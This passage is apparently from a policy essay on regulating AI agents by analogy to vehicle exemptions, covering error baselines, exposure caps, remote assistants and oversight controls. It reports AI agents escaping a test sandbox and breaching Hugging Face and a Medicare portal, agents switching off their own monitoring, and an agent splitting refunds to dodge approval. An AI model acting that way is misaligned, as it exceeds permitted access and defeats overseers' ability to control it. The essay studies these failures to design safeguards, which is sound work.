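For coding agents, one candidate for the human baseline is the share of software changes that cause a failure and need a quick repair. DORA, a research programme at Google, surveys software teams about this every year. In 2024 the figure ranged from about 5% in the best group of teams to 40% in the worst. These are the teams' own estimates, and many of the teams already used AI, so the baseline is no longer purely human. The measure also gives a broken button the same weight as a deleted customer database. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands measured something more specific, but it gives a baseline for people approving an agent's actions, not for people writing code.

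Payments are easier to audit. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, has reviewers check a random sample of claims every year. They estimated that 7.7% of spending in its traditional programme in 2024 was improper. Much of this was counted as improper because paperwork was missing or insufficient, and some of those payments may have been correct. A company replacing its payment clerks with an agent could do a similar audit of the clerks' work, but it should separate wrong payments from badly documented ones. It would have to do the audit before the clerks left, because it could not measure their error rate afterwards.

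Newman-Toker and colleagues (2023) estimated that American doctors miss or misdiagnose serious diseases about 11% of the time, with rates ranging from 1.5% for heart attacks to 62% for spinal abscesses. A medical agent could therefore beat this average while missing three times as many heart attacks as doctors do, provided it was better at diagnosing other diseases. A benchmark for a medical agent should set separate error limits for at least the most dangerous conditions.

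The best way to compare people and software is to assign cases to them at random. A Swedish trial did this with more than 100,000 women screened for breast cancer. Radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual process, in which two radiologists read the scans. The software only reads scans, so it is not an agent, and a radiologist still made the decision. But the trial compared the new process with the whole existing one, including the second reader. Someone replacing a clerk and a supervisor with an agent should likewise compare the agent with the two together, since the supervisor catches some of the clerk's mistakes.

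### Why a good average can hide a bad day

The 3/*n* rule looks much more encouraging for agents than for cars. If clerks send one payment in 1,000 to the wrong account, an agent needs only 3,000 correct payments in a row to show that it is probably no worse, and it might make those in an hour. But the rule assumes that the trials are independent, and they may not be when copies of one agent do all the work.

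Suppose an agent's copies make a million payments a day for 300 days without a mistake. If each payment were an independent trial, the failure rate would almost certainly be below one in 100 million. But the agent might have a flaw that affects every payment on a day with unusual conditions, such as when a bank changes the format of its account numbers. For that kind of failure, the company has only 300 trials, one for each day. By the 3/*n* rule, such failures could still happen on up to 1% of days, or between three and four days a year, with a million wrong payments each time.

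Most real failures would fall between these extremes. Survey statisticians handle a similar problem by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of cases in each group and *ρ* measures, from 0 to 1, how strongly outcomes in the same group are correlated. If each day's million payments form a group, a *ρ* of only 0.001 would make the 300 million payments worth roughly 300,000 independent ones, so even a small correlation can greatly reduce the effective sample size. The formula is only a rough guide for very rare failures, and nobody can estimate *ρ* well from a record with no failures.

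Clerks can also share a mistake, for instance if they all learned from the same faulty manual, but they work slowly and one of them may notice it. Two systems with the same average error rate can therefore do very different amounts of damage. If a team of clerks makes 1,000 wrong payments over a year, the company can correct about three a day, but if an agent makes all 1,000 in one minute, the money may be gone before anyone looks.

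A rule for agents should therefore limit the worst hour or day as well as the average. A company could give a new version 1% of the payments at first, so that a flaw affecting every payment would cause 10,000 wrong payments on the first day instead of a million. That would not help with a flaw that appears only at the end of the tax year, when the new version might be handling every payment. For that, the company would also need an hourly cap on the money its agents can send, enforced by a system that does not run on the same model.

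## Granting exemptions while the rule is rewritten

NHTSA took ten years just to propose an amendment to the brake standard, and a company with a finished car may not survive a wait that long. US law therefore lets NHTSA grant an exemption, which is time-limited permission to deploy a product that does not meet a standard, usually with conditions. These conditions are one of the few ways NHTSA sets rules in advance for how an automated driving system (ADS) operates on the road.

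### How Part 555 works

Part 555 of the federal vehicle regulations sets out the procedure. A manufacturer must show that it fits one of four grounds:

- **Hardship.** Complying would cause it substantial economic hardship, and it has tried in good faith to comply.
- **A new safety feature.** The exemption would make it easier to develop or field-test a feature that is at least as safe as the standard requires.
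- **A low-emission vehicle.** The exemption would make it easier to develop or field-test such a vehicle without unreasonably lowering its safety.
- **Equal overall safety.** Complying would prevent the company from selling a vehicle that is at least as safe overall as one that meets every standard.

NHTSA must also find that the exemption is consistent with the public interest and the aims of the vehicle safety law, according to *Zoox* (2026), its request for comments on Zoox's petition. Hardship exemptions last up to three years and are open only to companies that make no more than 10,000 vehicles a year. Other exemptions last up to two years and cover at most 2,500 vehicles in any 12-month period. Companies can apply to renew them.

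The grounds for an exemption differ in what the company has to compare. In its comment on the Zoox petition, MEMA (2026), which represents parts suppliers, cited the ground for new safety features. That ground requires the new feature to be as safe as the standard it departs from. Zoox applied on the ground of equal overall safety, which looks at the whole car, so better crash avoidance might make up for weaker glass, for example. This trade-off is reasonable if the same people get the benefit and bear the risk, but it is harder to defend if passengers gain and pedestrians lose.

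### Four petitions in eight years

| Vehicle | Applied | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GM's Cruise AV, a car based on the Chevrolet Bolt | January 2018 | GM withdrew the petition in 2020 |
| Nuro's R2, a delivery vehicle with no cabin | October 2018 | NHTSA granted it in February 2020 |
| GM's Cruise Origin, a robotaxi with facing seats | February 2022 | GM withdrew the petition in 2024 |
| Zoox's robotaxi | August 22, 2025 | NHTSA granted it on July 31, 2026, for parts of eight standards |

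GM waited 14 months for NHTSA to ask for public comments on its first exemption petition, and later gave up on the car it covered in favour of the Origin.

Nuro's petition was much easier to decide. The R2 carried goods at up to 25 mph and had no passengers. Nuro needed relief from only three requirements: mirrors, a windshield of approved glass, and a backup camera whose picture switches off when the vehicle moves forward. NHTSA granted the petition on the low-emission ground. It also required Nuro to report on how the ADS performed and to consult the communities where the R2 would operate. NHTSA used these conditions, which had little to do with mirrors or glass, to gain some oversight of the driving.

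Through exemptions, NHTSA can set conditions only on vehicles that need one. In October 2023, one of Cruise's robotaxis in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The robotaxi was a converted Bolt that still had its steering wheel, so it needed no exemption. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits after the accident, and GM stopped work on the Origin the next year.

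### The Zoox grant

NHTSA took just over 11 months to answer Zoox's petition for a temporary exemption. NHTSA's *Zoox, Inc.--Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2025) gave notice of the petition in September 2025. The agency then asked Zoox for more information about the vehicle, its automated driving system and the company's operations, and opened a 30-day comment period in March 2026.

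Zoox's exemption runs until July 31, 2028, according to NHTSA (2026). It covers parts of the standards for defrosting, wipers, lamps, rear visibility, brakes, interior impacts, glass and crash protection. NHTSA accepted Zoox's argument that its vehicle was at least as safe overall as a compliant one and that requiring full compliance would keep it off the market.

That finding seems to rest mainly on the equipment. Carrier Management (2026) quotes Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, as saying that Zoox's systems "exceed the equivalent performance requirements of a compliant vehicle". But he added that the agency still wanted to make sure the ADS would "operate appropriately". NHTSA had no driving standard against which to judge the ADS, so it dealt with the driving through conditions:

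- **Operating limits.** NHTSA will issue "Operational Authorizations", which it may update and expand as the technology matures. Permission to build the vehicles is therefore separate, at least in part, from permission to use them.
- **Remote assistants.** Besides keeping a remote assistant on duty, Zoox must base all its remote operators in the United States.
- **Reports.** Zoox must report every month, and must also report incidents such as crashes and inappropriate stops on the road. NHTSA will adjust the conditions according to how the vehicles behave.
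- **Stopping.** NHTSA can order the whole fleet to stop, and Morrison said it could "pull the exemption if we see major safety issues".

Zoox also cannot sell the vehicles to the public.

NHTSA waived the requirements for a brake pedal and mirrors but, as a condition of the exemption, required a remote person who could stop the vehicle. That person does not approve each turn or lane change, so the condition preserves only part of the driver's role. The person can still intervene in time to stop harm and deal with situations the ADS cannot handle.

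The adjustable authorizations are probably the most useful part of the grant. With a fixed exemption, NHTSA would have had to decide in July 2026, with very little evidence, how the vehicles could operate in July 2028. NHTSA had said in March that it might change operational terms by letter and publish the letters. This is quick, but the formal comment period came before the grant, and the public may not get another one for later changes. Zoox also asked NHTSA to keep parts of its submissions confidential, so outsiders can read what NHTSA allows without seeing all the evidence behind it.

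Zoox had a federal exemption but still had to meet state requirements for paid rides. Smart Cities Dive reported that the company was working with regulators in Nevada and California to meet them.

The 2,500-vehicle cap is only one way to limit exposure. Zoox's earlier demonstration exemption applied to vehicles on an attached list, and NHTSA required the company to ask again before adding any other vehicle that needed an exemption, even one of the same model. A list gives a regulator tighter control but would be tedious to update for a growing fleet. NHTSA now wants to make Part 555 more flexible, and its planned changes include a rule that would let it extend exemptions to vehicles built before the grant.

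### The truck that could not put out a triangle

When a truck stops on a road or its shoulder for anything other than ordinary traffic, the driver must set out warning devices, usually three reflective triangles, within ten minutes. A truck with nobody on board cannot do this. By early 2023, Waymo and Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, had asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) to let such trucks use flashing amber beacons on the cab instead. FMCSA, which regulates trucking companies, can grant an exemption for up to five years if doing so would probably be at least as safe as applying the existing rule.

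Of the 51 public comments, 25 were in favour, 25 expressed concern and one was neutral. FMCSA refused the exemption in December 2024. Its *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation; Application for an Exemption* (2024) gives unusually specific reasons, many of which would apply to a weak application for an AI agent.

The companies relied on two studies. Waymo sponsored the first, in which the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute observed 48 drivers on a test track. After a curve in daylight, all 12 drivers detected and recognised the stopped truck when it had triangles, but only nine of 12 did when it had beacons. In the second, Aurora parked a truck beside a Texas motorway and recorded how more than 7,000 passing vehicles responded. Overall, slightly more of them responded to the beacons than to the triangles, but fewer did in five of the eight combinations of road shape and lighting.

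The result on the curve could have been due to chance. If three of the 24 drivers were going to miss the truck whatever device it had, all three would have been in the beacon group about 11% of the time. But the companies had to show that beacons were as good as triangles, and a study that small could not rule out a serious disadvantage. Aurora's study was also brief, with about 64 minutes of beacon testing.

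Neither study measured how drivers respond to a stopped truck with no warning device, and a larger sample would not have fixed that. Most drivers may move over simply because they see a truck on the shoulder. If so, beacons and triangles would get similar scores even if the beacons had no effect.

People had also switched on the beacons in both studies, so the results did not show that an ADS would do so, or how quickly. FMCSA pointed out that a driver can place a triangle well behind the truck, where it warns approaching traffic earlier. A light on the cab has to be visible from farther away to give the same warning, which may be impossible on a bend.

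The breadth of the request made these gaps worse. The companies wanted an exemption that would let every operator of driverless trucks in the country use "any configuration of similar effectiveness". FMCSA worried that operators would decide for themselves that their versions qualified. It invited a new application with a clearly defined device and a narrower scope.

Aurora objected to the delay as well as the result. In *Standing Up for Safety*, a post on the company's website, Fisher (2025) complained of "two years of silent review". Aurora sued on January 10, 2025, according to CDLLife's *Driverless trucking company takes FMCSA to court in war over warning triangles*.

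FMCSA then took a smaller step, giving Aurora a three-month waiver in October 2025. The agency would reissue it if it found no violation or safety problem, and Aurora was to drop its lawsuit, according to CCJ's *FMCSA grants warning-device waiver to autonomous trucking company* (2025). Other companies could use the waiver after notifying the agency. FMCSA issued the last waiver for July 10 to October 9, 2026.

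Meanwhile Aurora applied for a full exemption. According to FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation; Application for Exemption* (2026), the company submitted the same two studies and data from the first waiver. Its 34 trucks had driven more than 500,000 miles, and none had been in a collision while stopped with its beacons on.

The high mileage is weak evidence that the beacons are safe, because they matter only when a truck has stopped, and they had been on for less than ten hours in total. By the 3/*n* rule, ten hours without a crash shows only that crashes happen less than about once in every three hours of beacon time, which would still be a terrible record. The true rate is almost certainly far lower, but these data can't show it. They are better evidence that the beacons worked reliably, since Aurora reported no faults or power problems.

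FMCSA granted the exemption on October 7, 2026, for five years. Garner-Bunch (2026), in *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles*, reports a mixed response from the industry. The terms, which Cruz (2026), in *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks*, describes, answer many of the objections from 2024:

| Objection in 2024 | Term in 2026 |
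|---|---|
| The device was too vague | Set mounting points and brightness |
| A power failure could disable it | Redundant power |
| Nobody had shown when an ADS would switch it on | On as soon as possible, within five minutes at most |
| FMCSA could not monitor the results | Annual reports, and notice of certain crashes within five days |
| Unknown companies could use it | Others may join, but must notify FMCSA and show they meet the conditions |
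| The data covered few places and conditions | Use only within each truck's validated operating area |

Trucks using the exemption also cannot carry passengers or hazardous materials. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers who own their vehicles, still opposed it, arguing that the evidence did not cover enough weather, lighting, traffic and road conditions. FMCSA concluded that the studies and test data, together with the new requirements, were enough.

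The new terms deal well with the vague description of the device and the lack of monitoring. They do less to address the thin evidence on visibility, since limiting where the trucks drive does not make a beacon easier to see around a bend. The law on truck exemptions also doesn't cap the number of vehicles, as Part 555 does. Aurora had 109 trucks when it applied and projected that thousands could be operating under the exemption within five years. A shorter first term, or a limit on numbers until the beacons had been used for a few thousand hours, would have suited the evidence better.

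FMCSA stressed a good argument for the exemption, which is that beacons spare drivers from walking into traffic to place a warning triangle. It had given this little weight in 2024 because the companies wanted the exemption mainly for trucks without drivers. The benefit was more relevant to Aurora's second application, which also covered automated trucks with a person on board. It would be greatest in ordinary trucks, which the exemption does not cover.

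### Why a voluntary programme failed

In January 2025, NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary program under which it would have overseen participating companies more closely, whether or not their vehicles needed an exemption. They would have given NHTSA outside assessments of their safety work and reported regularly on their operations. NHTSA would have set terms for each company and offered some of them a new way to get an exemption.

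Before NHTSA withdrew the proposal in June 2026, industry doubted that many companies would join, and safety advocates thought it was too weak. These objections could both be right, because a company that could already sell an ordinary car with an ADS had little reason to accept more scrutiny, and the companies with the weakest safety records would have had the least reason.

Exemptions avoid this problem as long as the company needs one. NHTSA can demand monthly reports from Zoox because Zoox wants to charge fares for a vehicle that does not meet the standards. If a company can certify a similar vehicle itself, as Zoox originally did, it can avoid the conditions. A regulator that relies on exemptions therefore also has to enforce the underlying rule.

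### An AI waiver for prescriptions

Utah has a programme for AI somewhat like Part 555. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax state rules for a company that agrees to conditions. In January 2026 the state announced an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI system questions patients and renews certain prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The agreement excluded controlled substances and required doctors to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system could renew prescriptions in that class without that review.

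Doctronic had published an earlier comparison of its system with human clinicians in 500 urgent-care cases. The system's treatment plans were consistent with the clinicians' in 99.2% of cases, and its leading diagnosis matched theirs in 81%. Like the beacon studies, this comparison measured something close to the exempted task but not the task itself. Unlike someone with a sore throat, a patient renewing a blood pressure medicine already has a diagnosis, and the main danger is that the system overlooks a new symptom or a second drug that interacts with the first. The comparison also measured only agreement, and the system and the clinician could both be wrong.

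The 250 reviewed renewals are more relevant. But even if the doctors found no mistakes in them, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2% under the 3/*n* rule. That may be acceptable if most errors mean a delayed refill, but not if they put patients in hospital. The calculation also assumes that the doctors notice every mistake, which the state could check by planting errors.

The EU's AI Act takes a more cautious approach in its regulatory sandboxes, where companies develop and test AI systems under an authority's supervision. As adopted in 2024, the act protects participants from certain fines if they follow the agreed plan in good faith, but they remain liable for harm to other people. The authority writes a report on the results, but the report becomes public only if both the company and the authority agree. This makes it harder to learn from failures, because the companies with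 the worst results have the most reason to refuse publication.

### Designing an exemption for AI agents

In another version of the electricity supplier example, a rule requires a clerk to approve every disconnection. The regulator is rewriting the rule, and the supplier wants its agent to disconnect customers without a clerk's approval in the meantime. If legislators have decided that a person must make this decision, the regulator should refuse. Otherwise, it has several choices to make.

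Manufacturers apply for exemptions under Part 555 because they build and certify the car. For an agent, the supplier is a better applicant than the developer because it controls the agent's permissions, the checks on its work and what happens when a customer complains. The developer would still have to provide its test results and give notice before changing the model. Other suppliers could join the exemption, as other trucking companies can, but only if they used the same model version, permissions and checks.

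To test whether a replacement is equivalent to the clerk, the supplier should compare three arrangements: the agent with the clerk, the agent with the proposed replacement, and the agent alone. Suppose 1% of disconnections are wrong under all three. The replacement would be equivalent to the clerk, but only because neither reduces wrong disconnections. Without testing the agent alone, the supplier would miss this and repeat the mistake in the beacon studies.

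**How to cap exposure.** Capping the number of cases makes more sense than setting a limit of 2,500 copies, since one copy might handle more cases than a whole department. The regulator can work out the cap from the harm it will accept. If it will accept at most ten wrongful disconnections before somebody notices a fault, and complaints take two days to arrive, it should allow five disconnections a day. Even if the agent got every case wrong, it would then make no more than ten wrongful disconnections in those two days.

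But a low cap also makes evidence slower to collect. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that fewer than one disconnection in 1,000 is wrong would take about 3,000 correct ones in a row, or 600 days at five a day. If the supplier instead confirmed every disconnection with the household within an hour, the same tolerance would allow ten an hour, and it could reach 3,000 in about 38 eight-hour days. A regulator can therefore encourage companies to detect mistakes quickly by allowing a higher cap to those that do. It can also raise the cap in stages, much as NHTSA plans to expand Zoox's authorizations.

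The truck waiver required companies to report crashes that happened while the beacons were on or when they should have been. Without the second condition, a company could leave out every crash in which the beacons failed to switch on. The supplier should likewise report wrongful disconnections that its replacement check missed and those in which the check never ran. It should also report the total number of disconnections, and the regulator should publish the totals even if some details stay confidential.

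The regulator should set an expiry date for the exemption and name the events that would suspend it sooner, such as a serious incident or an untested change of model. It should also say at the start what results would persuade it to amend the rule, so that it does not keep renewing the exemption instead. Ending an exemption for cars is awkward because the cars have already been built, and NHTSA has noted that an exemption's terms may apply for a vehicle's whole useful life. Software is easier to switch off, but by then the supplier may have dismissed the clerks it would need to take over the work.

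The exemption should require a fallback that suits the task. A supplier can stop disconnecting customers until it has hired people again, and the main cost is some unpaid bills. A pause in prescription renewals could leave patients without medicine, so a company with an exemption like Doctronic's would need enough doctors on call to take over the same day.

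## Supervising agents without approving every action

If a regulator lets the electricity supplier's agent work without a clerk's approval, the regulator has to require other ways to limit the damage from the agent's mistakes. At least six controls can help. The table defines each by its function, so the regulator would not have to rewrite the rule whenever the supplier changed its software.

| What the rule requires | What it protects against | How it fails | How an inspector would notice |
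|---|---|---|---|
| **Limited access:** the agent can reach only what its task needs | Harm outside the task | Staff add a permission for one job and forget to remove it | Try forbidden actions from the agent's account |
| **Selective approval:** a person decides before a grave or irreversible action takes effect | Wrongful disconnections | The agent splits a large refund into small ones that need no approval | Add up related actions and plant wrongful cases |
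| **Delay:** the customer can cancel an action before it takes effect | Mistakes the customer can recognise | The warning goes to an old address | Open test accounts and try to cancel |
| **Monitoring:** software detects harmful actions and alerts a person in time to act | Harm that nobody listed in advance | The monitor is off, or staff cannot keep up with the alerts | Plant harmful actions and time the response |
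| **Stop:** all the agent's activity ends within a stated time | Faults that spread quickly | Other copies keep running, or queued commands still go through | Use it without warning in a busy hour |
| **Records:** a reviewer can reconstruct what the agent did | Harm that nobody saw at the time | The agent can edit the log, or nobody reads it | Compare the log with the billing system's own data |

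Selective approval gives the reviewer time to think. If the agent takes 2,000 actions a day and 20 of them are disconnections, a clerk working eight hours would have about 14 seconds per action to approve everything, but 24 minutes per action to approve only the disconnections. Yan's experiment suggests that people do not automatically look harder when they get fewer requests, so the supplier would still have to test the clerk with planted cases.

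Deciding which actions are serious is harder. Even correcting an address can be serious, because a mistake could send the final disconnection warning to another house, and the family would not learn about the debt until their power was cut off. The rule should therefore define a serious action by its possible effect, such as leaving a household without power.

A delay works well for disconnections because customers know whether they have paid and have a strong reason to object. The delay has to come before the power goes off, because reconnecting a home does not undo a night without heating. A mistaken refund is easier to reverse, so the supplier could let it go through and correct it later.

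### What remote assistants do

Robotaxi companies already run large fleets without anyone approving each turn. In early 2026, Aurora (2026) and six other developers of automated vehicles answered questions from US Senator Edward Markey about their remote assistants, the people who help the vehicles from a distance. An assistant typically looks through the vehicle's cameras and answers a question or suggests a path, for example around an unusual road closure. The automated driving system (ADS) then decides whether it can follow the advice safely.

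What assistants can do varies by company. May Mobility's assistants can approve a manoeuvre outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour, a form of selective approval. Tesla's assistants can drive a car directly, at up to 10 mph, as a last resort.

Waymo's assistants do not watch the cars and respond only when a car requests information, according to *Advice, not control* (2026). Waymo's letter to Markey adds that the automated driving system resolves the vast majority of its requests before an assistant answers. This is less than human supervision, and it works only if the car detects that it needs help, since a car that is wrong but confident sends no request. NHTSA required more of Zoox, whose exemptions call for an assistant ready to stop any vehicle.

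In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Each assistant probably covered fewer active cars than that, because some were parked or charging, but Waymo keeps its operating ratio confidential. As a rough comparison, Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles before loosening the rule, according to a comment reposted in Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*.

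Asking a person can also introduce an error. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a human assistant gave the car incorrect information. Waymo's cars can reject bad advice, but this one didn't. If an agent acts on a person's answer, its records should include the question and the answer so that a reviewer can tell whose mistake it was.

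### When 1,500 cars needed help

The San Francisco power cut of December 20, 2025 overloaded this arrangement. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

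Most of the cars' software could probably have handled the dark traffic signals. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sent requests for confirmation faster than staff could answer them.

A small increase in requests can cause a very long wait. Suppose 70 assistants can handle a total of 140 requests a minute. They keep up when cars send 120 a minute, but at 200 the backlog grows by 60 every minute. After an hour, 3,600 requests are waiting, and a new one will take about 26 minutes to reach a person. These figures are invented because Waymo has not published the real ones, but any team with a fixed number of people has a request rate above which the backlog keeps growing.

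Several companies told Markey that a vehicle stays safe if nobody answers, because it can pull over or stop. That is reasonable for one vehicle, but 1,500 stopped cars can block a city. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so somebody might have had to move them in a particular order, which would be hard for an assistant who handles each car separately.

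People outside the company could not get through either. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one call spent 53 minutes on hold. If stopping an agent depends on reaching someone by phone, those calls need a dedicated line and staff, because the emergency that prompts them may also be keeping the ordinary staff busy.

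Waymo's main remedy was to have its cars ask people for help less often. A Waymo manager told a city hearing that the company can now inform the whole fleet of a regional outage, so that cars do not need to contact an assistant at each dark traffic light, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This makes sense for dark lights, which the cars had mostly handled well, but it may not help in the next emergency. Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He also wants regulators to require proof that robotaxis would cope with an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

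Zoox instead monitors how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, takes robotaxis out of service, according to its letter to Markey. This approach would also suit AI agents. The electricity supplier, for example, could slow its agent down whenever the queue for human review grew too long. An inspector could test this by sending a week's worth of alerts in an hour.

### How developers monitor their agents

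AI developers now use software instead of people for much of the supervision of agents, as Anthropic did when it replaced most of Claude Code's permission prompts. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write that AI monitors, often built from the developer's own models, are the main oversight of agents inside the laboratories. They propose that independent evaluators work inside a company and test specific claims about its monitors, such as that the monitors cover every place where the company uses agents internally, or that they would detect an agent that had gone rogue.

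OpenAI had a gap in its monitoring in July 2026, when agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report on the breach, which concludes that the monitor the company now uses, which was not running at the time, would have alerted the security team more than a day earlier. OpenAI was judging its own monitor with hindsight, so the claim about early detection deserves some caution. But an inspector could have found the gap by comparing a list of running agents with a list of monitored ones.

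Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also attributes the company's incidents in the summer of 2026 to both a failure of operational security and the models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The company improved its containment and monitoring while it studied the models' behaviour.

Monitoring may be getting harder. Most monitors read an agent's actions and written reasoning, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey gives this as the first reason for Anthropic's interpretability team to work on tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Anthropic already uses such tools in some monitors, but the team wrote in December 2026 that they are not yet reliable enough to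 be a primary line of defence.

Even a good monitor can produce more alerts than people can read. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, 100 of them harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless ones will produce about 1,090 alerts, 90 of them real. If staff can read only 200 alerts, chosen at random, they will see about 17 of the 100 harmful actions, even though the monitor flagged 90. A rule should therefore be based on how many harmful actions the monitor and staff stop together.

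### Keeping the stop and the records out of the agent's reach

In October 2026 OpenAI reported cases in which its agents had weakened their own monitoring. An agent can do this without trying to escape oversight. For example, if someone asks it to speed up a slow program, it might switch off the logging that slows the program down. Whatever the reason, a control that the agent can change may fail when the company needs it.

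The stop and the records must therefore not depend on the agent. For the supplier, the stop should run from an account that the agent cannot use, and should cancel both the agent's access and any commands waiting in the billing system. The billing system should write the records and send copies to a store where the agent cannot change or delete them. The agent should also be unable to change the monitor's settings, including the list of people it alerts.

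The supplier could also make the agent's access expire every few minutes unless the monitor confirms that it is working. Some robotaxis similarly move to a safe place and stop if they lose their connection. But the blackout is a reason to consider what an automatic stop will do. Pausing disconnections does little harm, but pausing an agent that restores power after a fault could leave people in the dark, so that agent would need a person ready to take over.

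The time limit for a stop should depend on how much damage the agent could do before the stop takes effect. If the supplier runs 200 copies of its agent and each takes one action a second, a stop that works within a minute allows up to 12,000 more actions. That might be fine for address corrections but not for disconnections.

### The Medicare breach

On June 19, 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on documents released by the government, reports that the agent retrieved public and non-public data from the portal after failing to get non-public data from another agency. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information.

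The government heard nothing until September. The delay had several parts, and each needs a different rule:

| Period | Length | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it, made by August 12 | Up to 54 days | A deadline for reviewing agents' records |
| From that record to OpenAI's email on September 10 | At least 29 days | A deadline for notifying those affected |
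| From the email to the first time anyone read it | About 36 hours | A contact point with staff on duty |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | Nine days | A duty to pass serious reports on |

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI wanted to finish its investigation before giving a detailed account, but later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Wanting to get the facts right is understandable, but the portal's owners needed to know about the weakness before they needed a full explanation. Until they fixed it, anyone else who found it could have used it. Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that the prime minister criticised the company for taking "way too long", and OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

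A rule can avoid this conflict by requiring two reports. When NHTSA let Zoox demonstrate its robotaxis in 2025, it required notice of any crash or injury within one business day. Video and police reports could follow as soon as practicable. For less serious events, such as a car stuck in a traffic lane for more than two minutes, NHTSA allowed five business days. Similarly, when a company learns that an agent has entered someone else's system without permission, a rule could require a short notice within a day or two and a full report later.

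Reporting rules should set a deadline for companies to review their agents' records, as well as a deadline for reporting any breach they find. Otherwise, a company that never looked would never have to report. The Hugging Face breach prompted OpenAI to review billions of earlier agent runs, which is how it found the Medicare breach. Without the Hugging Face breach, the Medicare breach might have stayed hidden for longer.

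The kind of event that triggers the duty matters, because a rule that covered only leaks of personal data might not have required OpenAI to tell Australia anything. The notice also has to reach someone who can act on it. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, notes that OpenAI used a general email address that the agency's staff checked once a day. A company should have to keep trying until a named person confirms receipt.

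### Oversight in name only

Some critics would say these arrangements give a company credit for having people in charge when those people control very little. One person cannot follow 43 cars, let alone thousands of agents, so the supervisor sees only what the software refers to them. If the monitor is built from the same model as the agent, it may overlook the same things. The public also has little way to check the oversight. All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their assistants step in, and his office found no federal standards for the work. After the blackout, Waymo did not give a state regulator the number of stalled cars or a timeline, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

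As critics say, a supervisor's presence does not prove that a system is safe, but requiring more supervisors would not necessarily help. The person in the automated test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona had only one car to watch. Waymo has few assistants, yet its cars have injured far fewer people than human drivers would have, which suggests that most of their safety comes from the automated driving system. The assistants mainly help cars that are stuck, so counting them as a safeguard against mistakes the cars do not notice would be misleading.

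AI agents have no comparable safety record, so their supervisors matter more, and a company that relies on those supervisors should have to publish how well they do. NHTSA got some of the information that Markey could not by requiring Zoox to report every month each unplanned occasion on which an assistant gave a vehicle confirmation or guidance. A regulator could require the electricity supplier to report how often its staff step in, how long they take to respond to an alert, and how many planted disconnections they stop before the power goes off. If the staff stop 90 out of 100, customers have real protection even though nobody watches every action, but the critics are right about a supplier whose staff stop only 10.

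## Worked example: rewriting a rule that a person must approve every payment

Suppose a wholesaler uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. Its board has adopted this rule: "An employee must approve each payment an AI agent makes." The wholesaler and all its figures are hypothetical. The example includes real payment rules and mistakes only to keep it plausible.

### How much work the rule creates

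The agent makes 2,000 payments a day. If an employee spends 90 seconds reviewing each one, the reviews take 50 hours, a full day's work for more than six people. If 0.5% of the payments are faulty, or ten a day, and reviewers catch 60% of those, they stop six and miss four.

A catch rate of 60% is plausible for people who are trying to find errors. That was the average across nine experiments in which more than 1,000 people checked spreadsheets for errors (Panko, 2016, *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*). In one study, experienced people worked faster than others but found no more errors.

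The wholesaler might well decide that 50 hours is too much and give the job to one person. At 10 seconds each, the 2,000 reviews take about five and a half hours. *Thinking is Bad* (2008), a paper on human error, notes that software inspectors find fewer errors when they rush. If the reviewer catches only 20% of faulty payments, which is still better than the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught, eight faulty payments get through every day. The wholesaler still complies with its rule because a person approves every payment.

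The Defense Finance and Accounting Service, which pays US military contractors, had a similar problem with volume. It had to examine every voucher above $2,500 before paying it. GAO's *Payment Processing* (2003) reports that about 55,000 vouchers a month were above that limit, but an independent review team examined only about 1,500 of them.

### What the rule assumes

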